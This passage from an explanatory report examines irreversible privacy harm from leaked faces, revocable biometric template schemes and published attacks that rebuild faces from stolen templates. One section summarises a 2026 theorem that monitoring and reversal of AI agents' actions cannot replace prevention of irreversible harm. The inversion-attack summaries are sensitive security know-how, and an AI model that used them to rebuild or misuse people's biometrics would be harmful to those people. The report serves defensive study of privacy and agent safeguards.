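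He uses both ideas to support what he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible loss and don't know how large or how likely it is, they should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open, with the amount depending on the details. The uniqueness sense doesn't give a figure, only a reason to treat the loss with particular care.

Sunstein himself raises the obvious objection that every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it, and things range from easy to impossible to restore. He answers that the word is useful only when the change is large and for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for a special principle. He concedes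 that if irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm more serious, the principle isn't very distinctive. It becomes distinctive when it refers to the value of staying flexible.

Another objection is that people in the future will be richer and know more, so it makes sense to leave some problems for them to fix. Sunstein takes this objection seriously for climate change, but it is weaker for faces, because better software also makes old photographs more useful to thieves.

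### Which sense fits a leaked face

Unlike a species that goes extinct, a face that leaks is not gone, and its owner still has it. What she loses depends on how someone uses the leak. If the danger is impersonation, she has mostly lost flexibility. She and her bank can no longer rely on her face alone to prove who she is, but she can log in another way and the bank can refund stolen money. Option value seems to cover this case well.

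If a woman is hiding from a violent former partner and a stranger can now find out her name from a photograph taken in the street, free credit monitoring is no substitute for the anonymity she has lost. This is closer to the loss of something unique. The loss isn't always permanent, since a child's face may change enough in several years that much software fails to recognise it. If hundreds of labelled pictures of someone are already online, one more leaked photograph may do little further harm, even though the leak can't be undone.

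This distinction affects who should decide. A company can reasonably weigh its own loss of flexibility, provided it also counts what its customers stand to lose. It is poorly placed to judge the value of someone else's anonymity. Sunstein adds that flexibility isn't always desirable, and that people sometimes bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did before he sailed past the Sirens. A law that bans some uses of face recognition outright gives up flexibility on purpose, which makes sense if legislators expect they or their successors will be tempted to allow them.

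Option theory can also describe the position of the person who discloses the data. *Valuating Privacy with Option Pricing Theory* (Stefan Berthold and Rainer Böhme, 2009) treats the disclosure of personal data like a financial option that the recipient can use later. It models how a person's attributes and those of the surrounding population change over time, and uses both in a standard method for pricing options. An old address soon stops identifying the person who lived there, but an adult's face changes slowly, so an option on it takes a very long time to expire. Options that last longer are generally worth more to their holders, so someone who gives away a photograph in exchange for a discount is probably accepting too little.

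### A theorem about prevention

Some safeguards prevent a harm, others catch it in progress, and others repair it afterwards. Option theory allows trade-offs between them, as when a cheap way to reissue templates made it sensible to store them immediately. A 2026 theorem appears to rule out such trade-offs for irreversible harm. It holds that neither review nor the ability to undo can replace prevention, however much an organisation spends on them.

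The theorem comes from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two US Federal Reserve researchers. The monograph covers AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as moving money or running code. An organisation that deploys an agent has three kinds of safeguard. It can review the agent's actions and block the harmful ones, ensure it can reverse actions or limit how far the damage spreads, or make a class of actions impossible.

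The organisation sets a limit on its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. Let θ be the smallest size of an irreversible loss, p the highest probability of such a loss in the attack scenarios under consideration, and 1 − τ the share of cases that count as the worst. Without any prevention,

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

With enough review and enough ability to reverse actions, the organisation can push its recoverable losses towards zero. By assumption, neither affects the irreversible losses, so the average loss in the worst cases can't fall below what the irreversible losses alone produce. Each irreversible loss is at least θ, and these losses make up at least a fraction p / (1 − τ) of the worst cases, or all of them if p is large enough.

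Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with invented numbers. The smallest irreversible loss is $50,000, its probability is about 0.59%, and the limit applies to the worst 1% of cases. The bound is then about $29,700, far above the organisation's limit of $2,500. In their simulation the actual figure is about $148,000, because most irreversible losses are larger than the minimum.

The theorem assumes that harms of each type add up, and that the organisation judges itself by expected shortfall against a finite list of attack scenarios. It also assumes that recoverable losses shrink exponentially as the organisation spends more on review and reversal, and that only prevention affects irreversible losses.

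The third assumption matters far more than the others, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result depends on it. If review can stop a share q of the irreversible actions, the bound is multiplied by (1 − q). With their numbers, review would have to stop about 92% of these actions to bring the bound below $2,500, and about 98% to bring the simulated loss below that amount. This is difficult but possible. They describe the assumption as a claim about how a particular system is built, which its operator has to defend case by case.

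The assumption about review is only partly true for a biometric database. The intruder at NYC Health + Hospitals copied files over more than two months, and faster detection would presumably have protected some of them, but review cannot retrieve files already taken.

The assumption that a harm cannot be undone is true of some harms and not others. In the worked example, the ability to reissue templates cut the cost of misuse from 60 to 5. This is consistent with the theorem, because misuse of stolen templates is no longer an irreversible harm once the templates can be revoked. The theorem still applies to harms that remain irreversible, such as those from stolen photographs or from a name that someone has already connected to a face. Preventing those harms means not collecting the photographs, deleting them before anyone steals them, or keeping the data on each customer's own phone so that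 one intrusion doesn't expose everybody.

Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish between a safeguard that is "very expensive" to give up and one that is "not for sale". A risk score with a large penalty for irreversible harm only makes the safeguard very expensive, since a big enough benefit will always outweigh the penalty. A hard limit removes the option of giving it up. A hard limit is the natural way to protect something unique, whereas a premium suits a loss of flexibility.

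A later chapter models an arms race between attackers and defenders. An organisation that monitors for attacks has to keep improving its monitoring as the attackers improve, but one that removes a dangerous capability altogether is protected however skilled attackers become. Similarly, encryption and monitoring have to protect a stored photograph of a face for as long as it could be useful, which may be decades, and against recognition software that nobody has written yet. If the organisation deletes the photograph before anyone copies it, it needs no further protection.

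## How revocable biometric templates are built

In the storage example, the company could cancel its face templates and issue new ones for a small fee. Whether a real operator can do this depends on what it stored when people enrolled. If it stored raw embeddings, new ones would be nearly identical, because the same network computes nearly the same numbers from the same face. A revocable system mixes something replaceable, usually a random key, into the template and must still recognise the person afterwards.

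### Why password methods fail

A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When the user types the password again, the site hashes it and checks that the two hashes are identical.

Cryptographic hash functions are designed to amplify small differences between inputs, as Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021) explain in their survey, *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*. In his lecture slides, *Privacy-Preserving Biometrics*, Busch (2025) gives the example of 01000101 and 01010101, which differ in one bit but have completely different hashes. Two photographs of the same person never produce identical templates. If a system rounds each embedding to 512 bits and hashes the result, and a new photograph of the right person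 has only a 1% chance of changing each bit independently, all 512 bits would match about 0.6% of the time. The system would therefore reject the right person on more than 99 of every 100 attempts.

Encryption can handle noise because the server can decrypt the stored template and compare it in the ordinary way. But Busch points out that the server must decrypt the template at every login, so an intruder on the server can start a login and read the decrypted template. Anyone who steals the decryption key can read every template, and changing the key afterwards doesn't protect the templates the thief has already read. Encryption still helps against a thief who gets a backup disk without the key.

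### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) is the second edition of ISO/IEC 24745, the standard on protecting biometric data. It sets out the first three of these requirements:

- Non-invertibility: nobody should be able to rebuild the original sample or template from what the operator stores. The standard's own word for this is "irreversibility".
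- Revocability: the operator can cancel and replace a stored template.
- Unlinkability: nobody should be able to tell that two protected templates, for instance at a bank and an employer, belong to the same person.
- Preserved accuracy: the protected system should recognise people about as well as an unprotected one. This comes from the companion standard on testing, ISO/IEC 30136.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A system that stored the same number for everyone would be perfectly non-invertible and unlinkable, but it could not tell people apart. Storing raw embeddings would lose no accuracy but offer no protection. Revocability also depends on unlinkability, because if a person's old and new templates still matched each other, a thief could go on using the old one.

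The standard divides a protected template into a pseudonymous identifier, which the system compares, and auxiliary data, which the system may need to recompute that identifier from a fresh sample. The two parts can be stored separately. Busch describes this as a way to balance the power of revocation between the person and the operator, since either could end the enrolment by destroying their part. The standard lists 11 arrangements for storage and comparison, from doing everything on a server to doing everything on a card the person carries. It doesn't cover the general management of cryptographic keys, although most of the constructions below depend on a key.

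### Distorting the image on purpose

Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle proposed cancelable biometrics in 2001. Their system distorts the image before extracting any features, in a way that a key k determines, and stores only the result:

template = features(T_k(image))

At each login, the system distorts the fresh image in the same way as the enrolled one and compares the two distorted versions. It never undoes the distortion. If the template leaks, the operator changes the distortion by picking a new value of its parameter, k.

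Busch illustrates two of their distortions. Grid morphing lays a grid over a photograph and bends it, and block permutation cuts the picture into squares and shuffles them. Shuffling gives weak protection, because anyone who knows k can put the squares back. It can also harm accuracy, since a feature near the edge of a square may land far away if the finger shifts by a millimetre.

In 2007 Ratha and colleagues added folding, which discards information that even someone with the key can't recover. Suppose a transformation moves each ridge point on a fingerprint from position x along a line to |x − 5|. Points at 3 and 7 both land on 2, so nobody can tell from the result where a point at 2 started. With 30 ridge points there would be 2^30 possible originals, about a billion. The real protection is lower because most of those arrangements wouldn't look like a fingerprint.

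### Random projection with a user key

BioHashing, which Andrew Teoh and colleagues developed in the 2000s, works on the embedding instead of the image. The key generates a list of random vectors r₁, r₂ and so on. The system multiplies each one with the embedding x and keeps only the sign:

bᵢ = 1 if rᵢ · x > 0, otherwise 0

The method stores the resulting string of bits and compares two strings by the share of bits that differ. In this small example, each embedding has three numbers and each key has two rows.

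| Key row | First photograph (0.6, −0.3, 0.7) | Second photograph (0.5, −0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, −1) | −0.1, bit 0 | −0.2, bit 0 |
| A: (1, 1, 1) | 1.0, bit 1 | 1.0, bit 1 |
| B: (1, 1, 0) | 0.3, bit 1 | 0.3, bit 1 |
| B: (1, −1, 0) | 0.9, bit 1 | 0.7, bit 1 |

Both photographs give the code 01 under key A and 11 under key B. The noise between the photographs does not affect the codes, so the system recognises the person under either key.

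Two bits are too few for a real system, because a random guess would succeed one time in four. Longer codes keep most of the information about similarity. If the key's rows are random, the chance that a bit differs between two embeddings is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The embeddings of the two photographs here are about 7 degrees apart, so about 4% of their bits would differ, or 20 bits in a 512-bit code. Embeddings of strangers are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so about half their bits would differ.

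Suppose a thief copies the code 01 and key A. The operator deletes both, draws key B and stores the new code, 11, when the customer next logs in. The stolen code no longer matches. The thief might also have invented an embedding, such as (0, 0.2, 1), that produces 01 under key A and so would have passed as the customer's. Under key B it produces 10 instead of 11, so revocation defeats this attack too.

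The stolen code and key reveal little about the face. The thief learns only that the third number in the embedding is larger than the first and that the three add up to more than zero, which is true of infinitely many embeddings. If he later steals key B and its code too, he also learns that the first number is positive and larger in size than the second. Every further leak narrows the possibilities. Researchers call combining leaks in this way a record multiplicity attack. Because of it, an operator can't keep replacing stolen templates forever without exposing more about the face.

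If the first photograph itself has leaked, revoking key A helps much less. The thief can run the photograph through the same network and get (0.6, −0.3, 0.7). If the operator keeps the keys on its server, he can simply hold the photograph up to the camera, and the server will apply key B and get 11. The only remaining safeguard is liveness detection. If key B is on the customer's phone or on a card, he also needs to get that key.

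### The fingerprint "reset" of June 2026

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that researchers had found a way to reset a fingerprint. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *The push to protect your fingerprints*, wrote that the technique lets users "update" their fingerprints. These reports were based on "Fingerprint template protection: cancellable biometrics" by Shaikh and Patel, in the *International Journal of Computational Vision and Robotics*.

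*Resetting your fingerprints* (2026), a summary from the publisher Inderscience, outlines a method for building revocable fingerprint templates. Software first finds distinctive points in the fingerprint image. A Fourier transform converts these data into frequency components, which index-of-maximum hashing turns into a compact code. A matrix operation then combines vectors securely.

Index-of-maximum hashing, introduced in 2017, is a relative of BioHashing. The system multiplies the template by several random vectors and stores only the position of the largest result. For example, applying the vectors (1, 0, −1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) to the first photograph above gives −0.1, 1.0 and 0.9, so the system stores the number 2. The second photograph gives −0.2, 1.0 and 0.7, so the system stores 2 again. Repeating this with many sets of random vectors produces a long code, and changing the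 vectors produces a new one.

So a user can reset only the stored code. Newkey-Burden introduces the study after reports that criminals could copy fingerprints from photographs on social media, but the study's method doesn't protect against this, because a fake finger would still match. He notes that the criminals would still need access to a physical scanner. According to Inderscience, the method performed about as well as existing ones on standard fingerprint datasets and resisted some attacks better, including attacks that combine several stolen templates.

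### Locking a secret with a biometric

Biometric readings are noisy, so hashing them fails. The fuzzy commitment scheme, which Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg built in 1999, instead hashes a random secret, which never changes. *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics* (Rathgeb and Uhl) describes how the scheme works.

At enrolment the system picks a random secret S and encodes it with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to repair a limited number of wrong bits. It combines the resulting codeword c with the biometric bits x by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. It then stores two things and discards the rest:

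δ = c ⊕ x, and h(S), the hash of the secret

At login, the system takes fresh bits x′ and computes δ ⊕ x′, which gives the codeword with errors wherever x and x′ differ. If there are few enough errors, the code corrects them, and the hash of the recovered secret matches the stored h(S). Some versions store a hash of the codeword instead.

Suppose the secret is 10 and the code repeats each bit three times, so c is 111000. If the biometric bits are 101100, the system stores δ = 010100. The next sample, 101110, differs in one place, and XORing it with δ gives 111010. A majority vote within each group of three recovers 10, and the system accepts the person. A stranger with the bits 010110 gets 000010, which decodes to 00, so the hash doesn't match.

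Anyone may see δ, which researchers call helper data. It is meant to reveal little about the biometric, but it necessarily reveals something. In the example, δ cuts the possible values of x from 64 to four, one for each possible secret. Anyone who learns the secret can compute x exactly. The same arithmetic applies to the iris system that Feng Hao and colleagues built, which used 2,048-bit codes to lock a 140-bit key. However long the iris code is, a thief with the helper data has at most 2^140 candidates. That is far too many to try, provided that the bits of the iris code are random enough for all the candidates to be equally plausible.

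To revoke an enrolment, the operator chooses a new secret, say 01, and locks it with a fresh sample. If the fresh bits are 101110, the new helper data is 101001. The old secret is now useless, but the old and new helper data can still be linked. Combining them by exclusive or gives 111101, one bit away from the codeword 111111. This always happens with codes of this type, because the two codewords combine into another codeword and the two samples nearly cancel out. A near match in six bits could be a coincidence, but one in 2,048 bits would show that the records belong to one person. The scheme therefore does not provide unlinkability if several organisations use it in this simple form.

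There is also no long-term key to protect from theft. The face or iris itself serves as the key, so someone with a good photograph of it and the public helper data can recover the secret, and can do so again after each revocation.

Fuzzy extractors, due to Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues, generalise the idea. They consist of two procedures:

Gen(x) → (K, P)

Rep(x′, P) → K, if x′ differs from x in no more than t bits

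Gen produces a key K, which should be indistinguishable from random bits, and public helper data P. Rep recovers the same key from a new sample. A related tool, the secure sketch, recovers the original template instead of a key.

*BlowLive* uses a fuzzy extractor for both blowing sounds and face images. The software turns each number in the embedding into a bit by comparing it with the median, and the extractor's key-generation function, Gen, mixes in a fresh random value R. To revoke a key, the operator runs Gen again with a new R. The server stores the key K itself, which makes the server worth attacking, although a hash of K would be enough to check a login.

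Rathgeb and Uhl report that schemes of this kind are generally less accurate than ordinary matching. The schemes divide the template into coarser steps, and the system can't align a new sample with the enrolled template because it has no access to that template.

### Gait and voice

*Security and Privacy Enhanced Gait Authentication with Random Representation Learning* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that combines random projection with a lock. Motion sensors, like those in a phone, record five seconds of walking, and a neural network converts the recording into a list of numbers. The system multiplies the list by a random matrix and keeps only the sign of each result, as in BioHashing. A new matrix produces a new string of bits.

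A lock-based scheme stores a set of locks instead of the difference between the biometric and a codeword. For every 1 in the codeword, the basic version locks a real piece of the biometric string, and for every 0 it locks a random piece. At login the system tries each lock with the new sample, writes 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't, and corrects the errors. Someone who sees only the locks can't tell which ones hold real pieces. The basic version isn't safe to use repeatedly for the same person, so Tran and colleagues add a random matrix and a stronger lock. Their system produced a 139-bit key and, in their tests, wrongly rejected people about 4% to 5% of the time and accepted no strangers.

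Speaker recognition networks also turn a recording into an embedding, so a system can project that embedding with a user key in the same way. A voice system can also change the phrase it asks for, which makes an old recording less useful. Neither step helps much against someone who can clone the voice and make it say anything.

### PolyProtect

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel designed PolyProtect specifically for neural-network embeddings. It takes m consecutive numbers from the embedding at a time and turns them into one number, using secret coefficients c and exponents e that are different for each person:

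p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c_m·v_m^e_m

The next group of m numbers gives p₂, and so on. For the embedding (0.6, −0.3, 0.7), the coefficients (2, −3, 5) and exponents (2, 1, 3) give 3.335. Someone who knows the result and both secrets has one equation with three unknowns.

In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) adapted PolyProtect for phones that aid workers use when handing out food and medicine. They chose it over homomorphic encryption and hashing partly because it runs quickly on a cheap phone. They also assumed that a thief would get the secrets as well as the templates, so the scheme has to be hard to invert even when the secrets are known.

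Setting m to 7 allows 5,040 orders of the exponents 1 to 7. A larger m would allow more, but the numbers in an embedding are all smaller than 1, so high powers shrink them almost to zero.

The groups can overlap. Without overlap, an embedding of 512 numbers becomes a template of 74. If neighbouring groups share six of their seven numbers, the template has 506. Recognition is more accurate with the longer template, but a thief who steals it has 506 equations for 512 unknowns. In the tests, a standard equation solver recovered nearly all the face embeddings from templates with this much overlap, but none from a single template with little overlap.

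Reissuing a template also gives the thief more equations. Seven non-overlapping templates made from the same stored embedding give 518 equations, more than the number of unknowns. Taking a new photograph for each new template should be safer, because the unknowns change slightly every time.

The system also needs the secrets every time it makes a comparison. To identify someone who hasn't given a name, the phone must transform the new photograph with each enrolled person's secrets in turn, so it has to store all of the secrets alongside the templates they protect.

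### Matching without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. The result, once decrypted, is the same as if the computer had worked on the originals. For two embeddings x and y:

Dec(Enc(x) ⊙ Enc(y)) = x · y

Here ⊙ stands for the encrypted version of the multiplications and additions in a similarity score. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires the private key. At enrolment the system encrypts the embedding and sends it to the database. At login it encrypts a new embedding, and the database server computes an encrypted score without decrypting either embedding. A separate party with the private key decrypts only the score and compares it with the threshold. In the iris system that Busch describes, only an authentication server holds the private keys.

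Comparing templates while they are encrypted avoids exposing them at every login, and in principle it loses no accuracy. The main practical obstacle is speed. Njungle, Jahns and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to fingerprints. *Secure and Scalable Face Retrieval via Cancelable Product Quantization* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version for searching face databases. The method cuts each embedding into 64 pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry from a short list of standard pieces. A cloud server compares the resulting rough codes to find the five best candidates, and the slow encrypted comparison runs only on those five. On one dataset this cut a search from 6.8 seconds to about a hundredth of a second with no loss of accuracy.

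The rough codes aren't encrypted, so Tang and colleagues protect them by using a key to randomly project the pieces and shuffle the lists. The organisation that owns the photographs decrypts the scores. If the codes leak, the organisation can rebuild them with a new key without asking anyone to enrol again.

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel stress that encrypted embeddings are only as safe as the private key. If a thief copies the database but not the private key, he can't read the embeddings, and the operator can re-encrypt everything under new keys. If he has both, he has the original embeddings. Even after the keys change, he can encrypt a stolen embedding under the new public key and submit it as if it came from a camera, unless the system checks where its data come from. Homomorphic encryption therefore protects templates well but doesn't by itself make them revocable. An operator could make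 them revocable by applying a random projection before encrypting.

### Cancelable face images

Most of these methods produce codes that ordinary face recognition software can't read. *FaceAnonyMixer* (Alam, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead produces an artificial photograph, which existing software can match like any other. It starts with StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic faces from a list of numbers arranged in 18 layers. Layers 0 to 2 mostly control pose and face shape, layers 3 to 7 control identity, and layers 8 to 17 control details such as hair.

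The software first finds the numbers z that would reproduce the real photograph. It then uses the person's key as the seed for generating a random artificial face, and swaps in that face's identity layers:

z_protected = [z_real(0–2), z_key(3–7), z_real(8–17)]

This simple swap hides the person well, but different photographs of one person under the same key produce faces that look like different people. Alam and colleagues therefore adjust the result in 50 small steps to make the new face less like the real one, make the versions from different photographs of the same person more alike, and preserve features such as expression.

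Changing the key produces a new face without retraining, whereas an earlier system, CanFG, had to retrain its network for every new key. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, recognition software still matched about 11% of the protected faces to the originals. *Parallel Prints* (Shukla, Kaur and Echizen, 2025) describes a similar method for fingerprints, which generates realistic prints that an operator can cancel.

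### Who holds the key, and who has to come back

In most of these constructions, revoking a template takes more than a new key, although operators often present it as a key change. A non-invertible template doesn't contain the information needed to compute a different one. The operator needs either a new sample of the person's face or finger or a stored copy of the original, and a stored copy is what a thief would want most.

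| Construction | Where the secret is | What a new template needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image distortion with folding | Key on the server or the person's device | New key and new sample |
| BioHashing, index-of-maximum hashing | Key on the server or the person's device | New key and new sample |
| Fuzzy commitment | Nowhere after enrolment; the biometric recovers it | New random secret and new sample |
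| Fuzzy extractor in *BlowLive* | Derived key on the server | New random value and new sample |
| PolyProtect | Coefficients and exponents on the device that compares | New secrets and new sample |
| Homomorphic encryption | Private key with the authentication server or data owner | New key pair only, but this doesn't cancel embeddings the thief has read |
| Cancelable face images | Key needed whenever the system makes a protected image | New key and new photograph |

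Bhatta and colleagues propose replacing the recognition network itself, which also requires the operator to process a photograph again.

Giving a new sample is little burden for people who use a service every day, since they present their faces at every login anyway. But the operator has to check who they are by some other means before enrolling them again, because a thief with a stolen template may try to enrol first. The operator should delete the templates of people who no longer use the service, since they won't come back to give a new sample.

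Where the key is stored matters at least as much. Keys on the server are convenient because customers have nothing to carry or lose, but one intrusion may expose both the keys and the templates. Storing the key on the customer's phone or card keeps it apart from the template and stops someone who has only a photograph. Much of the security then comes from the phone or card. In tests by Stragapede and colleagues, a fingerprint network had an error rate of about 40% on dusty field scans. Adding secret parameters cut it to about 7%, but it returned to about 40% when impostors had the victim's parameters. The fingerprint contributed very little, and nearly all the improvement came from a secret that the operator could have replaced like a password.

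## Laboratory attacks on stored templates and tests of revocation

A thief can turn the numbers in a stolen template into a picture of the victim's face, which the operator cannot cancel even if it cancels the template. To test this attack, researchers take templates of people whose photographs they hold, rebuild the faces from the templates alone, and measure how often recognition software accepts the results.

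### Faces rebuilt from plain embeddings

*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) assumes that the attacker has a stolen face embedding and can run any photograph through the network that computed it, but cannot see the network's internal workings. The attacker runs strangers' photographs through the network and uses the resulting pairs of photographs and embeddings to train a second network, which produces a picture from an embedding. Shen and colleagues did this with 70,000 unnamed portraits from Flickr. Their network draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, then the skin, and finally the complete picture.

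They attacked ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, and tested the attack on LFW, a standard collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000, ArcFace matched 99.9% of the rebuilt faces to the photographs that the stolen embeddings came from. Matching a rebuilt face to a different photograph of the same person is harder. That test represents what would happen if the operator cancelled the stolen template and made a new one from a new picture. The table gives the results.

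| Test photographs | Network checking the rebuilt face | Accepted when 1 stranger in 100 gets in | Accepted when 1 stranger in 1,000 gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ArcFace, the attacked network | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| LFW | ElasticFace, which the attack never used | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| AgeDB | ArcFace | 52.7% | 33.0% |
| AgeDB | ElasticFace | 44.6% | 24.9% |

The attack worked almost as well on ElasticFace as on ArcFace, so a face rebuilt from one organisation's templates may also pass at another that uses different software. It did much worse on AgeDB, a collection of photographs of 568 famous people at widely varying ages, presumably partly because genuine pictures taken decades apart are also harder to match.

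These thresholds are looser than the 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires for logins, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work at that standard. But attacks are improving quickly. In the LFW test with ArcFace at 1 in 1,000, the method in *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scored 63%, while the newer one scored 95%.

Shen and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 85% of participants judged the pictures from the new attack closer to the originals than those from three earlier attacks. The survey ranks the attacks, but doesn't establish whether a colleague or a bank clerk would recognise the victim.

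### When the thief can't use the network

A thief who copies a database may not know which network computed the embeddings. Until recently, that ignorance was a good defence. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) took four earlier attacks trained on ArcFace embeddings and tested them on embeddings from other networks. At a threshold that accepts 1% of strangers, the rebuilt faces passed about 1% of the time, the same rate as strangers' faces.

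For their own attack, they sort the recognition networks published since 2015 into five families by how each network spreads its embeddings out in space, and train one specialist part on each family. Another part estimates which family a stolen embedding belongs to and blends the output of the specialist parts accordingly.

They then tried the attack on embeddings from seven networks it had not been trained on. The earlier attacks could process embeddings from only six of these. On those six, between 35% and 47% of the new attack's rebuilt faces matched the original photograph at the 1% threshold, and between 25% and 37% matched at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Against a different photograph of the same person, the rates were about 20% and 16%. On ArcFace embeddings, the new attack did worse than attacks that specialise in ArcFace, with 76% of its faces matching a different photograph at the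 1% threshold, compared with 88% to 99% for the specialised attacks.

Keeping the network private still cuts the thief's success by more than half, but it no longer protects people reliably. All seven networks are published academic work, so a company's unpublished network might resist the attack better.

### Image encoders that nobody built for faces

Companies also compute embeddings for purposes other than recognising people, such as finding duplicate or doctored pictures in a large collection. The networks that produce them, called encoders, learn from images of all kinds, but the pictures they process often contain faces. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) measured how well these embeddings identify people. They all work for Persona, an identity verification company, and they note that privacy rules on face recognition create demand for non-biometric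 encoders.

Researchers tested CLIP, which matches pictures with captions; two versions of DINO, which learns from unlabelled pictures; and SSCD, which detects copies. They trained a simple matcher on each encoder's embeddings and set it to make about one false match in 10,000. On one collection of celebrity photographs, the matchers recognised 16% to 20% of same-person pairs with CLIP, 4% to 10% with the other encoders, and 94% with ArcFace.

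George and colleagues also tried four kinds of inversion attack, which rebuilt acceptable faces from 67% to 100% of face recognition embeddings but from at most a few percent of the general ones. They judged success at a lenient threshold, where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, which makes the low figures more convincing and the high ones less so.

The leakage from general encoders, which they describe as minimal, is small compared with face recognition. But random guessing would succeed only about 0.01% of the time, so even a 5% success rate is hundreds of times better than chance. The estimates are also rough, since each test used only 80 people. An organisation with a searchable index of pictures therefore shouldn't assume that it is useless for identifying people.

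As a remedy, George and colleagues find and remove the directions in the embedding that distinguish one person from another. DINO and CLIP remained nearly as good at classifying ordinary images afterwards. With CLIP, however, the matcher still recognised 12% to 15% of pairs in the same celebrity photographs.

### Fingerprints and voices

Researchers have studied inversion much more for faces than for other traits. Traditional fingerprint systems store a list of minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. In 2007 Raffaele Cappelli and colleagues rebuilt fingerprint images from standard templates, which engineers had long assumed held too little information for this. The images had a high chance of deceiving commercial recognition software, but probably not a human expert.

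An attacker may hardly need to invert a voice template to imitate the speaker. In 2018 Ye Jia and colleagues at Google connected a speech synthesiser to a network trained to tell speakers apart. The network turned a few seconds of somebody's speech into an embedding, which the synthesiser used to read out new sentences in a similar voice, even for people absent from its training data. A leaked embedding from a compatible speaker recognition system could serve the same purpose, though Jia and colleagues did not attack a login system. A thief can usually get a recording more easily than a template.

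### Breaking fuzzy extractors

Template protection is meant to prevent all this, but Guo, Qian and colleagues had already regenerated faces from some templates that their designers thought were safe. Fuzzy extractors come with a more formal promise that leaked helper data is harmless.

Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, tested this promise for face embeddings. Most fuzzy extractors don't suit face embeddings because they correct flipped bits, not small shifts in a list of numbers. Prabhakar and colleagues found only two with practical settings for such shifts. They examined one, Facial-FE, along with a version of it to which they added randomness and a scheme modelled on the other.

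Facial-FE uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in space. At enrolment, the system finds the lattice point nearest to the embedding and stores the offset between the two, along with a hash. At login, it shifts the new embedding by the same offset, which usually brings it close to the same lattice point, so the system can recompute the hash. Suppose the embedding were a single number, 4.3, and the lattice were the whole numbers. The offset would be −0.3, which hides the 4 but reveals the .3. Hundreds of such remainders together reveal a lot about a face.

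Prabhakar and colleagues measured how much the offset helps an attacker who also has photographs of about 10,000 people. The attacker's uncertainty about the stored secret fell from 3.6 bits, equivalent to 12 equally likely candidates, to 0.02 bits, or almost none. They warn that these figures depend on the number of photographs and don't estimate how varied human faces are, but the drop shows that the offset leaks information about the secret.

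They then trained an image generator on the helper data of about 9,000 people and used it to rebuild 1,000 faces of other people from each of three collections. The face network accepted between 61% and 99.8% of the rebuilt faces as the victim's, depending on the collection and the version of Facial-FE. Three earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.8% to 5.5% of the time against the randomised version, so it would have looked safe without an attack designed for it. Prabhakar and colleagues also cite tests of networks trained to resist inversion. Attackers could still re-identify at least 30% of users when the network was accurate enough to be useful.

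The third scheme uses a new random lattice for each enrolment, and one stolen record reveals little. But each record supplies 120 equations about an embedding of 180 numbers, so two records made from the same embedding are enough to solve for it. Prabhakar and colleagues exactly recovered all 1,000 embeddings they tried. This is a serious flaw in a scheme meant for revocation, because if an operator makes the replacement template from the same stored embedding, a thief who steals both templates can recover that embedding.

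#### A replacement and its proof

Their own scheme, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. It divides the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, moves each block to the nearest lattice point, and stores only a hash of the result and the hash's key. At login the system repeats this with a new embedding and accepts the person if at least four of the 21 hashes match. None of the attacks did better against Snapper-FE than guessing.

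Snapper-FE is less accurate than the unprotected network. On one collection, it accepted 84% of genuine attempts and 4% of strangers, compared with 91% and 0.6%. Taking several pictures at each login and using the majority result improved Snapper-FE's rates to over 92% and under 2%.

A false match rate of 4% is 400 times the maximum NIST allows. At that rate, someone who tried 25 strangers' photographs could expect one to be accepted, without attacking the template. Prabhakar and colleagues treat impersonation as separate from privacy and leave it to future work.

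They also prove that the stored hashes look random to an attacker if each block of a face embedding is hard to predict even for someone who knows all the previous blocks. They haven't measured whether real faces meet this condition, which appears demanding. The hashes are 32 bits long. By the theorem's formula, keeping the error to about 1 in 1,000 per block requires roughly 50 bits of unpredictability in each block, or more than 1,000 bits for the whole face.

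By comparison, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Differences between photographs of the same person add some unpredictability, but the scheme must tolerate most of those differences to recognise people. If real faces are less unpredictable than the proof requires, the proof doesn't apply to them, although that alone would not give anyone a working attack.

### When the thief has the key as well

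Many cancelable schemes look strong when the user's key stays secret, so tests are more informative when they assume the attacker has it. Stragapede and colleagues used the harshest setting in the international testing standard, in which the attacker knows the software, the templates and every user's secrets. This is realistic in their case because aid workers carry all of these on phones that someone could steal.

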